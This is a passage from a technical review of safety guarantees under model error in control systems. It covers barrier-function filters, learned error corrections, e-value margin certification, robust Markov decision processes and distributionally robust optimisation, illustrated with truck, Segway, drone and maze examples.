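With the robust filter, the truck never entered the unsafe region in five of the nine settings, and in the other four it went in by at most 1.27 metres. The best settings added less than 5 metres to the following distance.

The proofs explain very little of this success. In the experiment, h never fell below 1.02 m, but with ε₀ = 4 and a constant gain, the theorem guarantees only that h stays above −202.5 m. The required gap is about 21.5 m when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s, so this bound would still hold with the truck about 180 m ahead of the car, and therefore doesn't rule out a collision.

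Letting the gain vary raises the proved floor to −4.38 m at almost the same following distance. This guarantee is meaningful at 16 m/s, where it still leaves about 17 metres between the vehicles. At a standstill the required gap is only 2 metres, so even the improved bound allows a collision, although the truck kept its full safe distance in all three runs.

The proofs are so pessimistic because they allow the disturbance to stay at 4.5 m/s² in the harmful direction indefinitely. With α = 0.1 per second, h would take tens of seconds to fall close to its lower bound under such a disturbance. A brake delay causes only a brief disturbance, and a truck traveling at 16 m/s stops within a few seconds of hard braking.

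Choosing between these settings by their proved floors would give the less safe one, at least in this manoeuvre. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the floor from −4.38 to −3.80 m, but the lowest observed h drops from 0.35 to −1.27 m. A larger λ weakens the extra braking while h is still positive, so the truck gets closer before the filter reacts strongly. The theorem only limits how far h can fall after that.

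The evidence for safety therefore comes mostly from a small number of test runs, all with the same braking leader. The 4.5 m/s² figure also comes from the same truck performing the same maneuver. A heavier load or overheated brakes could produce a larger mismatch, and the theorem provides no way to detect it.

### Learning the error

If the floor depends on the model error, learning the error from data and correcting for it can raise the floor. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this improves the guarantee.

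A model can be wrong about many things that don't affect safety. For example, an error in a truck's modeled engine temperature may have no effect on the gap to the car in front. Taylor and colleagues therefore measure only the difference between the real rate of change of h and the predicted one. They call the resulting guarantee projection-to-state safety, because it projects an error in many state variables onto the single number h. It works like input-to-state safety, with this projected error as the disturbance. If the projected error never exceeds δ̄, then h never falls below −δ̄/α.

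This also makes the learning problem easier, because the method only has to learn a single correction to the rate of h rather than the full dynamics. The correction has one part that depends on the state and another that also scales with the action. After each episode, the method uses the new data to improve the correction, and the filter uses the improved version in the next episode. The worst error that remains after learning becomes the new δ̄ in the formula, so halving it halves the distance between the floor and zero.

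Taylor and colleagues tested this on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled platform. In simulation, it had to stay within one metre of its starting point, with realistic delays and sensor noise. On the real machine, the barrier function limited how far and how fast the Segway could tilt while its controller tried to follow a path that would otherwise have tipped it over. In both cases, the learned correction reduced the worst error and raised the lower bound on h, and the measured h stayed above that bound.

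The experiment confirms the link between learning error and safety, but the floors are weaker evidence than they look, because Taylor and colleagues set δ̄ to the largest error in a completed run and then computed the floor for that same run. The theorem needs a bound that holds in every state the system might reach. A new path could take the Segway into states with little training data, where the correction may be worse than none.

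Training also usually reduces the average error, but the floor depends on the worst error, so a correction can become much more accurate on average without raising the floor.

### Who supplies the error bound?

Each of these guarantees needs a bound on the model error, and both experiments got it by observing the machine. This is reasonable engineering, but the largest error seen in past runs can't bound the error in future runs without a further assumption. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, propose a way to test margins while the system is running and to state how likely the test is to be wrong.

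One method adds a margin c to the barrier condition, so the filter requires a predicted next value of at least (1 − γ)h + c. After each step, it computes the barrier loss, which is the amount by which the real h fell short of the prediction, or zero if it didn't. The real system satisfies the barrier condition without the margin whenever the loss is at most c, so it remains to determine how often the loss exceeds c.

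For each candidate margin, the method tests the hypothesis that the loss exceeds it with probability at least r at every step, where r is a risk level that the designer picks. The test uses an e-value, a number that measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + s(r − Z)

where Z is 1 if the loss exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and s is a constant that sets how strongly each observation counts. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.5, a clean step multiplies the e-value by 1.05 and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55.

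The e-value is like the money of a gambler who bets that the margin is large enough. If the hypothesis is true, meaning the margin is too small, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth never grows. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The method rejects the hypothesis and certifies the margin if the e-value reaches 20, so a margin that is too small has at most a 5 per cent chance of being certified. In the example, reaching 20 takes 62 clean steps in a row, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. Each exceedance sets the test back by about 12 clean steps.

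This has two advantages over an ordinary statistical test. The method can check the e-value after every step and stop as soon as it reaches the threshold, which would invalidate most standard tests. The steps also don't have to be independent or follow a fixed distribution. That matters here because the margin affects the actions, the actions affect the next state, and the next state affects the next loss. Standard forms of conformal prediction, covered later, don't handle this kind of loop well.

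The method can also test many margins at once without raising the total chance of error. A loss that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one, so the evidence for a larger margin is at least as strong as the evidence for a smaller one.

However, a certificate of this kind shows only that the risk was below r at some moment during the test, and it may no longer be. For example, Trakas and colleagues ran their test on simulated daily losses on a stock, and on day 725 it certified a loss limit of 2.3 per cent at a risk level of 5 per cent. The risk was below 5 per cent on that day but later rose back above it.

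To use a certificate for control, the method needs a known limit on how fast the risk can rise as the state, the action and the disturbances change. The designer tests at a risk level r below the level they are willing to accept, and the difference is a buffer. The certificate expires once the risk could have risen by more than the buffer. New tests start at regular intervals to replace the old ones, and if no valid certificate is left, the filter returns to a large fallback margin.

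### Certified margins in a maze

Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot navigating a maze with walls and cones. Random disturbances shifted the robot's position by up to 1 centimetre per step, and the fallback margin was also 1 centimetre. They accepted a 30 per cent risk per step that the loss would exceed the margin. They ran 200 trials of each version.

With the fallback margin throughout, the robot took 54.4 seconds on average and never violated the barrier condition. With no margin, it took 48.7 seconds and violated the condition in 24.9 per cent of steps. In one typical setting, the best version of the new method cut the average margin by about half, and the robot took 51.3 seconds and violated the condition in 7.4 per cent of steps. A violation here only means that h fell faster than the condition allows, and the robot may still have been well inside the safe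 set.

An existing method that adjusts the margin after each loss did almost as well on these averages, with 51.2 seconds and 8.0 per cent. But it controls only the long-run frequency of exceedances, and in 65.5 per cent of its trials the risk rose above 30 per cent at some point. The risk never rose that high in 200 trials with the certified margins, which supports the theorem.

The time saved depends on how much the designers know about the risk. The simplest version of the method, which used general limits on how fast the risk can rise, kept 97 per cent of the fallback margin on average in the same setting and saved no time. This isn't surprising, because the designers allowed the distribution of disturbances to shift by up to 0.0005 in total variation per step, which alone would use up their buffer of 0.05 in 100 steps, or 20 seconds. The best version did better because it used information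 that a real robot's designers may not have, namely the exact shapes of the obstacles and the fact that disturbances come from all directions equally often.

A 30 per cent risk per step is also a poor guide to the risk over a whole journey. Trakas and colleagues bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a given horizon by one minus a product of per-step probabilities, plus the chance that the tests were wrong. This bound has the same form as the previous section's formula for accumulating errors. In the setting above, it reaches 100 per cent after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds.

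A much lower risk level would make the bound useful but would need far more data. To certify a risk of 1 in 100,000 per step with 95 per cent confidence, even the fastest version of the test needs about 300,000 steps without an exceedance, which takes more than eight hours at ten steps per second. The buffer would also have to be similarly small, and the drift that the designers allowed in the maze would use it up in one step.

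The floor from the start of this section gives a much stronger guarantee for the same robot. Its loss can never exceed 1 centimetre, the smallest margin the method could choose was 0.3 centimetres, and γ was 0.25. The margin therefore leaves at most 0.7 centimetres of error uncovered per step, and h can never fall below −2.8 centimetres, however long the journey. Small exceedances do little harm even when they are frequent, because the feedback keeps correcting them.

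This guarantee comes entirely from the fallback margin. Trakas and colleagues assume that the designer already knows a margin that the loss never exceeds and that always leaves the filter a possible action. In the simulation, this is true by construction. The e-values then show when a smaller margin is good enough, which saves time, but they don't help a designer who has no reliable worst case. For the real truck, the closest thing to a fallback is the limit of 4.5 m/s², which is only a measured value with some room added.

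## What does a robust Markov decision process guarantee inside and outside its uncertainty set?

When the next state is random, an engineer can guard against model error by computing one guarantee that holds for many transition kernels. A robust Markov decision process replaces the nominal kernel with an uncertainty set, which contains every kernel the engineer considers possible. The goal is to find the policy with the best worst case over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game in which the controller picks a policy and an adversary then picks the kernel in the set that is worst for it. The adversary is only a device for the calculation, and the method does not assume that the environment is hostile.

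robust value = max over policies π of [ min over kernels P in the set of value(π, P) ]

Let π* be a policy that attains this maximum. Since the robust value is π*'s minimum over the set,

value(π*, P) ≥ robust value, for every kernel P in the set.

For a safety question, the adversary in a robust Markov decision process chooses transition probabilities from the uncertainty set to maximise the probability of failure. The maximum is an upper bound on that probability for every kernel in the set. The bound therefore holds for the real system if the real kernel belongs to the set, but it is not guaranteed for kernels outside it.

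The machine from the second section has a failure probability of 0.00001 per step in the nominal model, and so about a 1 per cent chance of failing within 1,000 steps. If the uncertainty set has a radius of 0.0001 in total variation, the adversary can raise the rate to 0.00011 per step, and the certified failure probability becomes 10.4 per cent. This bound holds for any real rate up to 0.00011. If the nominal model was right, the bound is more than nine percentage points higher than it needed to be.

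### One update by hand

Searching over all policies and all kernels at once would be hopeless for most problems. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed that the search splits into small pieces if the adversary can choose the next-state distribution for each state and action independently. Such a set is (s,a)-rectangular. Write U(s,a) for the distributions it allows after action a in state s. The robust value V(s) of starting in state s then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

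V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all next states s′. To solve the equation, an algorithm starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Suppose a truck can be far from the car ahead, near it, or crashed. Each step without a crash earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the current value estimates are V(far) = 8, V(near) = 5 and V(crashed) = 0. When the truck is near, it can brake or change lanes. The engineer has a lot of data on braking and little on lane changes, so the uncertainty set for lane changes has a larger radius.

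*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) measures the radius in total variation, so the adversary's best move is to shift as much probability as the radius allows from the most valuable next state to the least valuable one.

| Action | Radius | Nominal probabilities (far, near, crashed) | Worst case | Nominal score | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
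| Brake | 0.02 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 6.76 | 6.62 |
| Change lane | 0.15 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.55, 0.28, 0.17 | 7.30 | 6.22 |

For braking, the worst case gives 0.48 × 8 + 0.48 × 5 + 0.04 × 0 = 6.24, and 1 + 0.9 × 6.24 is about 6.62, which becomes the new guess for V(near). A planner using the nominal model would change lane, but the robust one brakes because there is too little evidence about lane changes to rule out a much higher crash rate.

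The extra minimisation adds little computing time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents algorithms for several common kinds of robust problem, and these often take only a logarithmic factor longer than solving the ordinary problem.

### An adversary stronger than any real system

Treating the errors for each state and action as independent makes the problem easy to solve, but it also lets the adversary combine errors that can't occur together. In Grand-Clément's example from the first section, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, an (s,a)-rectangular adversary can give both actions a 0.4 chance of reaching the good state, although the two chances must add up to 1 in the real system.

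Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that a weaker assumption is enough. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary still chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. In the example, a controller that flips a fair coin to choose between the two actions now reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. This raises the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.5, but it requires a random policy and an adversary that can't see how the coin lands before choosing p. The assumption about the adversary is reasonable for brakes and wind, but Suilen and colleagues say papers often leave it implicit.

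Uncertainty sets are harder to handle when errors in different states are linked. For example, a truck's mass is the same at every speed, so an error in the mass affects all states together. If a set can contain arbitrary links of this kind, even finding the worst kernel for one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The argument starts from the old puzzle of deciding whether a round trip through n towns on a given map of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once.

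1. Each town is a state, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of the roads leaving it. The probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1, which links the states.
2. The process starts in a home town and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there, so the adversary wants it to return as rarely as possible.
3. The rule about incoming roads limits the average return time to n steps. Because of discounting, irregular return times with the same average would give the controller more reward.
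4. The value can therefore fall to its lowest conceivable level, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if every return takes exactly n steps. This is possible only if the round trip exists.

A fast method for finding the worst kernel would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. According to Ho and colleagues, (s,a)- and s-rectangular sets are essentially the only uncertainty sets that allow a step-by-step solution, like the Bellman equation, for every reward function.

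Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use geometry to show how much a rectangular set can add to the set of plausible kernels. If the plausible kernels form a ball, the smallest rectangular set around them is like a box, with corners where every error is large at once. The ball fills 79 per cent of the box in two dimensions but only about 0.25 per cent in ten, and the share falls exponentially with the number of states.

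The set's volume doesn't measure how much the guarantee weakens, though. Suppose a delivery has 20 stages and fails if any stage fails. Each stage has an estimated failure probability of 1 per cent, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the set allows errors of two standard errors, the adversary puts every stage at 3 per cent, and the delivery fails with a probability of 46 per cent. If the 20 estimation errors are independent, they partly cancel, and allowing two standard errors on their sum gives a failure probability of only about 25 per cent. But if one cause, such as worn brakes, raises the risk in all 20 stages, the real system may lie at the corner of the set that the adversary picks, in which case 46 per cent is not too cautious.

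Kumar and colleagues propose giving the adversary one error budget for the whole transition kernel. The resulting uncertainty set is a union of (s,a)-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among state-action pairs. The usual proof of NP-hardness does not apply to this set.

Robust values computed over rectangular sets also don't account for what a controller could learn. Suppose p in Grand-Clément's example is either 0 or 1 and never changes. A controller can flip a coin on its first visit, see where it ends up, and choose the right action from then on. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 in the good state, this strategy guarantees a value of 4.29, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37. If the adversary could pick p again at every visit, the first observation wouldn't help the controller choose later actions, and 2.37 would be the best possible guarantee. But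 the lower guarantee also holds for systems that change over time, as long as the kernel stays in the set at every step.

### Building the set from data

Engineers usually centre the uncertainty set on the estimated kernel and choose its radius so that the set contains the real kernel with a given probability, as Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019) describe in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*. A common choice in formal verification is the interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability, such as 0.60 and 0.75. Standard verification programs such as PRISM can compute robust policies for these models.

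In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) build a robust Markov decision process for a drone whose mass is between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. The wind is random, so they model it with probabilities. The mass is fixed but unknown, and they have no basis for saying which values are likely, so they guard against every value in that range.

The method divides the drone's positions and speeds into regions, and each region becomes a state. Each action is an attempt to reach a target area. For every recorded sample of the random noise, the method computes a box containing everywhere the drone could end up, for any mass in the range. If 12,000 of 20,000 boxes lie entirely inside a region and 15,000 at least touch it, the probability of landing there is between roughly 0.60 and 0.75. This interval is then widened to allow for the limited number of samples.

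This last step can largely determine the result for rare events. To set the upper limit, Badings and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the observed frequency, where N is the number of samples and β is the accepted chance of error. If 20,000 samples contain no failures and β is 0.01, the upper limit is 1.07 per cent. An exact calculation for the same data gives 0.023 per cent. Over 100 steps, the failure probability could be as high as 66 per cent under the first limit and 2.3 per cent under the second.

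All the intervals must be correct at once, so their chances of error add up. With 480 regions and 480 actions, an overall confidence of 99 per cent requires β to be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Because β enters through a logarithm, making it this small only doubles the allowance for sampling error.

The confidence level is the probability that the data will produce an uncertainty set containing the true model, which is separate from the probability of failure. Suppose a certificate bounds the failure probability at 2 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Before the data are collected, the overall chance of failure is at most 3 per cent, the sum of 1 per cent for a set that misses the true model and 2 per cent for a failure despite a correct set. Once the data are collected, the set either contains the true model or it doesn't, and running the controller more cautiously won't change that.

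The uncertainty set also protects against the optimism that comes from choosing the policy that looks best. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) proves that if the set has a suitable radius, the robust prediction of a policy's cost is an upper bound on its real cost with high probability. Planning on the estimated distribution alone doesn't guarantee this. Ramani gives an example in which, at every sample size, the predicted cost fails to bound the real cost with the required confidence if that confidence is above a certain threshold.

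### A drone of unknown mass

Badings and colleagues tested what happens if the designer ignores uncertainty about the drone's mass. The simulated drone had to reach a position at least 8 units away within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. They made the random noise almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass. One controller used the intervals described above, and the other assumed that the drone weighed exactly 1 kilogram. Each had a certified probability of success for every starting state.

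When the real mass was at the edge of the range, the controller that ignored the uncertainty fell below its certified probability from 6 per cent of the starting states, while the robust controller did so from none. In sample flights at 0.75 kilograms, the non-robust controller left the safe set and the robust one reached its goal.

An average of 6 per cent for a mass error of 25 per cent matters because the certificate was supposed to hold from every starting state, and nothing in the calculation would have shown which states were affected. The robust controller's guarantees also held well beyond the range of masses it was designed for. One likely reason is that its intervals allow the drone to be heavy in one region and light in the next. This is physically impossible, but guarding against it leaves some slack for drones with masses outside the range.

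### When the real kernel lies outside the set

The theorem gives no such slack in general, but the simulation lemma from the second section limits the damage. Let Q be the real kernel, and suppose the set contains a kernel P whose total variation distance from Q is at most η for every state and action. Write B(η) for the largest loss that an error of this size can cause an unprotected policy. Then

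value(π*, Q) ≥ value(π*, P) − B(η) ≥ robust value − B(η).

The first inequality applies the simulation lemma to the robust policy. The second is the robust guarantee, which holds for P because P is in the set. The same argument shows that the real probability of failure within H steps is at most the certified probability plus 1 − (1 − η)ᴴ.

If the set consists of all kernels within a radius ρ of the nominal one, and the real kernel is at a larger distance d, then η is at most d − ρ. A suitable P is the mixture of the nominal and real distributions that gives the real one a weight of ρ/d. This mixture is at most ρ from the nominal distribution and d − ρ from the real one. The set therefore covers ρ of the model error, and the remaining d − ρ can do as much harm as it would without any protection.

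The guarantee doesn't fail abruptly at the edge of the set, but it can weaken very quickly beyond it. If the machine's real failure rate is 0.00101 per step, it is 0.0009 outside the set with radius 0.0001. The bound on failure within 1,000 steps rises from 10.4 per cent to 69.8 per cent, and the real probability is about 64 per cent. This machine has no actions to choose from, so robust planning couldn't make it safer. A larger radius would only have made the certificate more accurate. In general, robust planning reduces the real risk only if it leads to a different policy.

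An engineer can also keep the policy fixed and recompute its worst case for larger radii. At a radius of 0.001, the exact worst case is 64 per cent. The calculation takes little computation when the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the resulting curve shows how quickly the guarantee would weaken if the original radius were too small.

More data do not necessarily bring the true model into the set. Ramani considers a policy computed from samples of one distribution but run under another. The bound on the loss has a statistical term, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a term for the difference between the two distributions, which remains. If an engineer records a drone's flights in summer and shrinks the set's radius as the data accumulate, the set may exclude winter conditions that it would have included with a smaller sample.

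### A target instead of a radius

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, try to avoid the boundary by dropping the uncertainty set. Robust satisficing considers every possible kernel, but it lets the return fall further short of a target τ the further a kernel is from the nominal one. The user chooses τ instead of a radius, which may be easier because a distance between distributions is hard to translate into real-world quantities, as *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) points out.

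The method plans how often the system should visit each state, with later visits discounted. Under the nominal kernel, the planned visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Under another kernel, the arrivals change and the two totals no longer match. The method requires that, for every kernel, the planned visits to state s exceed the starts plus discounted arrivals by at most k(s) times the kernel's distance from the nominal one. It minimizes the sum of all the k(s) while keeping the planned return at or above τ.

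The proportional shortfall thus applies to visits, but a short calculation extends it to the return. Planned visits that don't occur are like extra starts that the real system doesn't have, and with non-negative rewards, each start is worth at most the largest possible value, V_max. If D is the distance between the kernels and K is the sum of the k(s), then

real return ≥ τ − D · K · V_max.

This bound applies to model errors of any size, but even a small error can push the return below the target. A robust Markov decision process, by contrast, guarantees the same minimum value for every model in its set. The satisficing approach therefore suits an engineer who can't justify any particular radius but can accept a return that falls gradually as the error grows.

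Ruan and colleagues compared the methods on river swim, a small standard problem. They gave each method the true kernel, then tested the resulting policies on 1,000 randomly altered versions of it. The table shows the return each method predicted and the median return it achieved, which is calculated from the differences they report.

| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median actual return |
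|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | none | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing | target at 90% of nominal | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing | target at 80% of nominal | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust | radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust | radius 0.9 | 20.2 | 54.3 |
| Robust | radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

The policies were about equally good on this problem, since the returns in the last column hardly vary. Increasing the radius from 0 to 1.5 cut the robust method's predicted return by four fifths but left its median return unchanged, so the conservatism was almost entirely in the certificate. Ruan and colleagues present these results as a success for satisficing, whose predictions were much closer to the actual returns.

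The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the robust predictions are lower bounds for the worst kernel in a set. If the median run only just reaches a target, almost half the runs miss it, so the target can't serve as a safety guarantee. However, in a separate test with kernels estimated from small samples, Ruan and colleagues found that satisficing policies usually also had better results in the worst 10 to 30 per cent of runs.

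### What caution costs

Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound how far the robust value can fall below the best value achievable in the real system when that system is inside the uncertainty set. For sets defined by Wasserstein distance, and under certain smoothness conditions, the gap grows at most in proportion to the set's radius.

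The constant of proportionality can be large. If the nominal model is correct, the gap is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the radius, where γ is the discount factor. In the paper's example, a gambler bets on whether the next toss of ten fair coins will show more heads than the last. The discount factor there is 0.45, so the bound is 2.6 times the radius. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 199 times the radius.

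A worst-case criterion can also fail to distinguish between good and bad policies. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, one of which always has twice the other's chance of reaching the good state. The smaller chance lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case both chances are zero, so every policy has the same robust value, and the standard calculation may return the worse action. The paper adds a second criterion, which selects, among the policies with the best worst case, one for which any other policy that does better under one kernel does worse under another. Such a policy always exists, has the same certified value, and takes only slightly longer to find.

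### A missing variable

An (s,a)-rectangular set can still give a valid guarantee when the state leaves out a variable such as battery voltage, even though no single kernel is then correct. In Ramani's version of the game, the adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a hidden variable can't affect the transitions in more ways than that adversary can. The guarantee holds if the set contains the next-state distribution for every value of the hidden variable, not just the average of those distributions.

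This condition can make the set so large that the guarantee is worthless. In the first section's example, 5 per cent of steps are icy, and the ice comes in patches a hundred steps long, so inside a patch the next step is icy 99 per cent of the time. If the state doesn't record whether the road is icy, the set must allow a 99 per cent chance of ice at every step. The adversary will then choose 99 per cent at every step, so the certificate is computed for a road that is almost entirely ice. If the set instead allows at most a 6 per cent chance, the certified probability of ten icy steps in a row is below one in a trillion, while the true probability is about 4.5 per cent.

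Data may not reveal that a model is missing a variable. Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.001 per step on dry days and 0.02 on wet ones, and one day in ten is wet. Without a weather variable, the recorded failure rate is 0.0029. Ten thousand steps spread over many days give an interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.004, which contains neither the dry rate nor the wet rate. A certificate based on this interval puts the probability of failure over 100 steps at no more than 33 per cent, but on a wet day it is 87 per cent. More data narrow the interval around the average and make the certificate look more reliable.

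The best remedy is to add the variable to the state, if the robot can measure it. Otherwise, it may be possible to bound the variable's effect. Badings and colleagues did this for a five-room building, where the full model had ten variables and was too large to divide into regions. They modelled each room separately and treated heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. The controller has to keep every room between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, so neighbouring rooms can differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the disturbance. This bound comes from physics and the safety requirement, so it doesn't depend on how often large differences appeared in the recordings. However, it covers only the influence they knew they had left out, and any other, such as an open window in January, would need its own bound.

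## What does distributionally robust optimisation guarantee, and how does the choice of distance matter?

A robust Markov decision process guards against errors in the whole transition kernel. Engineers often trust their equations of motion but know little about the wind, the sensor noise or the position of obstacles. In that case they can write

next state = f(state, action, w)

where f is a known function and w is a random disturbance, so that all the uncertainty lies in the distribution of w. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the plan that does best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many newspapers a vendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

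In safety problems, the requirement is usually a worst-case chance constraint:

Q(danger) ≤ limit, for every distribution Q in the ambiguity set.

An ordinary chance constraint requires the probability of danger to be below a limit only under the nominal distribution, P̂. The worst-case version requires this under every distribution in a chosen set, so it guarantees that the real probability of danger is below the limit if the real distribution belongs to that set.

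Because w has the same distribution in every state, this approach can avoid some of the impossible combinations of errors that a rectangular set allows. But it covers only errors that the engineer has included in w. The brake delay that made the truck's filter fail is an error in f, so an ambiguity set for the wind would not have helped.

Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, and some of these are implausible. Suppose a truck's emergency stops end 10 metres from the obstacle on average, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If the distances follow a bell curve, the probability of a collision is about 3 in 10 million. But the set also contains a distribution in which the truck hits the obstacle once in 26 stops and otherwise stops 10.4 metres away. The certified failure probability is therefore 3.8 per cent.

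Most recent methods use all distributions within some radius of P̂, which is often the empirical distribution, where every recorded sample has the same weight. The choice of distance determines which departures from P̂ the guarantee covers.

### What each distance allows after 1,000 safe trials

Suppose a truck makes 1,000 emergency stops in tests and never hits the obstacle, so P̂ gives failure a probability of zero.

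The usual Kullback–Leibler ball contains every distribution Q for which KL(Q‖P̂) is at most the radius. This divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P̂ rules out, so the ball only allows changes in the weights of recorded outcomes. If no failure was recorded, no distribution in the ball can include one, however large the radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) that if the real distribution is continuous, a ball of this kind around a set of samples never contains it.

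The ball is more useful around a smooth nominal model that gives failure some probability. If that probability is 0.1 per cent, a radius of 0.01 allows it to rise to about 0.8 per cent. An engineer can therefore keep the worst case to about 0.8 per cent simply by requiring a failure probability of at most 0.1 per cent under the nominal model.

Reversing the arguments, to KL(P̂‖Q), gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set, which contains the distributions under which the recorded data would be reasonably likely. If Q assigns probability q to failure, only 1 − q is left for the recorded outcomes, so the divergence is at least −ln(1 − q). A radius r therefore allows a failure probability of up to 1 − e⁻ʳ, or about 0.3 per cent for r = 0.003. This agrees with ordinary statistics, since a truck that fails in 0.3 per cent of stops has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 1,000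 tests.

A total variation ball of radius 0.01 allows a failure probability of 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of the probability can be moved anywhere, including to failures, without leaving the ball.

With Wasserstein distance, it matters how far the probability moves. If every test stop ended at least m metres from the obstacle, a ball of radius r allows a failure probability of at most r/m:

1. Let q be the probability of failure under Q. Turning P̂ into Q means moving an amount q of probability from safe outcomes to failure.
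2. All of this probability moves at least m metres, so the average distance moved, counting the probability that stays put, is at least qm.
3. For any Q in the ball, the least possible average is at most r. Hence qm ≤ r, and q ≤ r/m.

If every stop ends exactly m metres from the obstacle, the worst-case distribution reaches this bound by moving a share r/m of the probability to the obstacle and leaving the rest in place. With m = 5 metres and r = 5 centimetres, the bound is 1 per cent. If the truck always stops at the edge of danger, so that m = 0, even the smallest ball contains a distribution under which failure is certain.

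This is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, which averages the distance moved. Order 2 averages the squared distance and takes the square root, which changes the bound to (r/m)². Order ∞ uses the largest distance any of the probability has to move. Failure is then impossible while r is below m, but may be certain once r exceeds m.

To compare the distances, suppose the 1,000 stops ended between 5 and 20 metres from the obstacle, and conditions then change in one of two ways. Either worn brakes make every stop half a metre longer, or ice makes one stop in a hundred 30 metres longer. The table gives the radius each set needs in order to contain the new distribution, and the failure probability that a set of that radius allows.

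| Distance | Worn brakes: radius needed | Failure allowed | Ice: radius needed | Failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(Q‖P̂) | none is enough | – | none is enough | – |
| KL(P̂‖Q) | none is enough | – | 0.01 | 1% |
| Total variation | 1 | 100% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.5 m | at most 10% | 0.3 m | at most 6% |
| Wasserstein, order ∞ | 0.5 m | 0% | 30 m | 100% |
| Real failure probability | | 0% | | 1% |

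Order ∞ suits small errors that affect every trial, and total variation suits large errors that affect few of them. Order 1 covers both at a moderate radius but overstates the risk in both cases. The engineer therefore has to know roughly what kind of error to expect before choosing a distance.

### Choosing the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose the radius so that the ball contains the real distribution with probability at least 1 − β. If the disturbance has k components and the engineer has a large enough number N of independent samples, the radius is

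r = ( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(k, 2))

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on k and on how quickly extreme values become rare. The formula requires extreme values to be exponentially rare, and the case k = 2 needs a slightly different version.

Halving the radius takes four times as many samples with one component, and 2ᵏ times as many with k components when k is at least three. For 12 components, that is 4,096 times as many. More components require more samples because every part of the real distribution has to move at least as far as the nearest sample, and samples are far apart in high dimensions. Spacing samples a tenth apart takes ten samples on a line of length 1, but a million in a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

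The problem is worse if the uncertain quantity is a whole sequence of disturbances. With four noise values per step, a 100-step sequence has 400 components, so the formula is useless unless the engineer can assume, for example, that the steps are independent.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say the formula gives radii that are too large in practice, and recommend choosing the radius by testing on held-out data. A bound on the cost of a plan can hold even when the real distribution is outside the ball.

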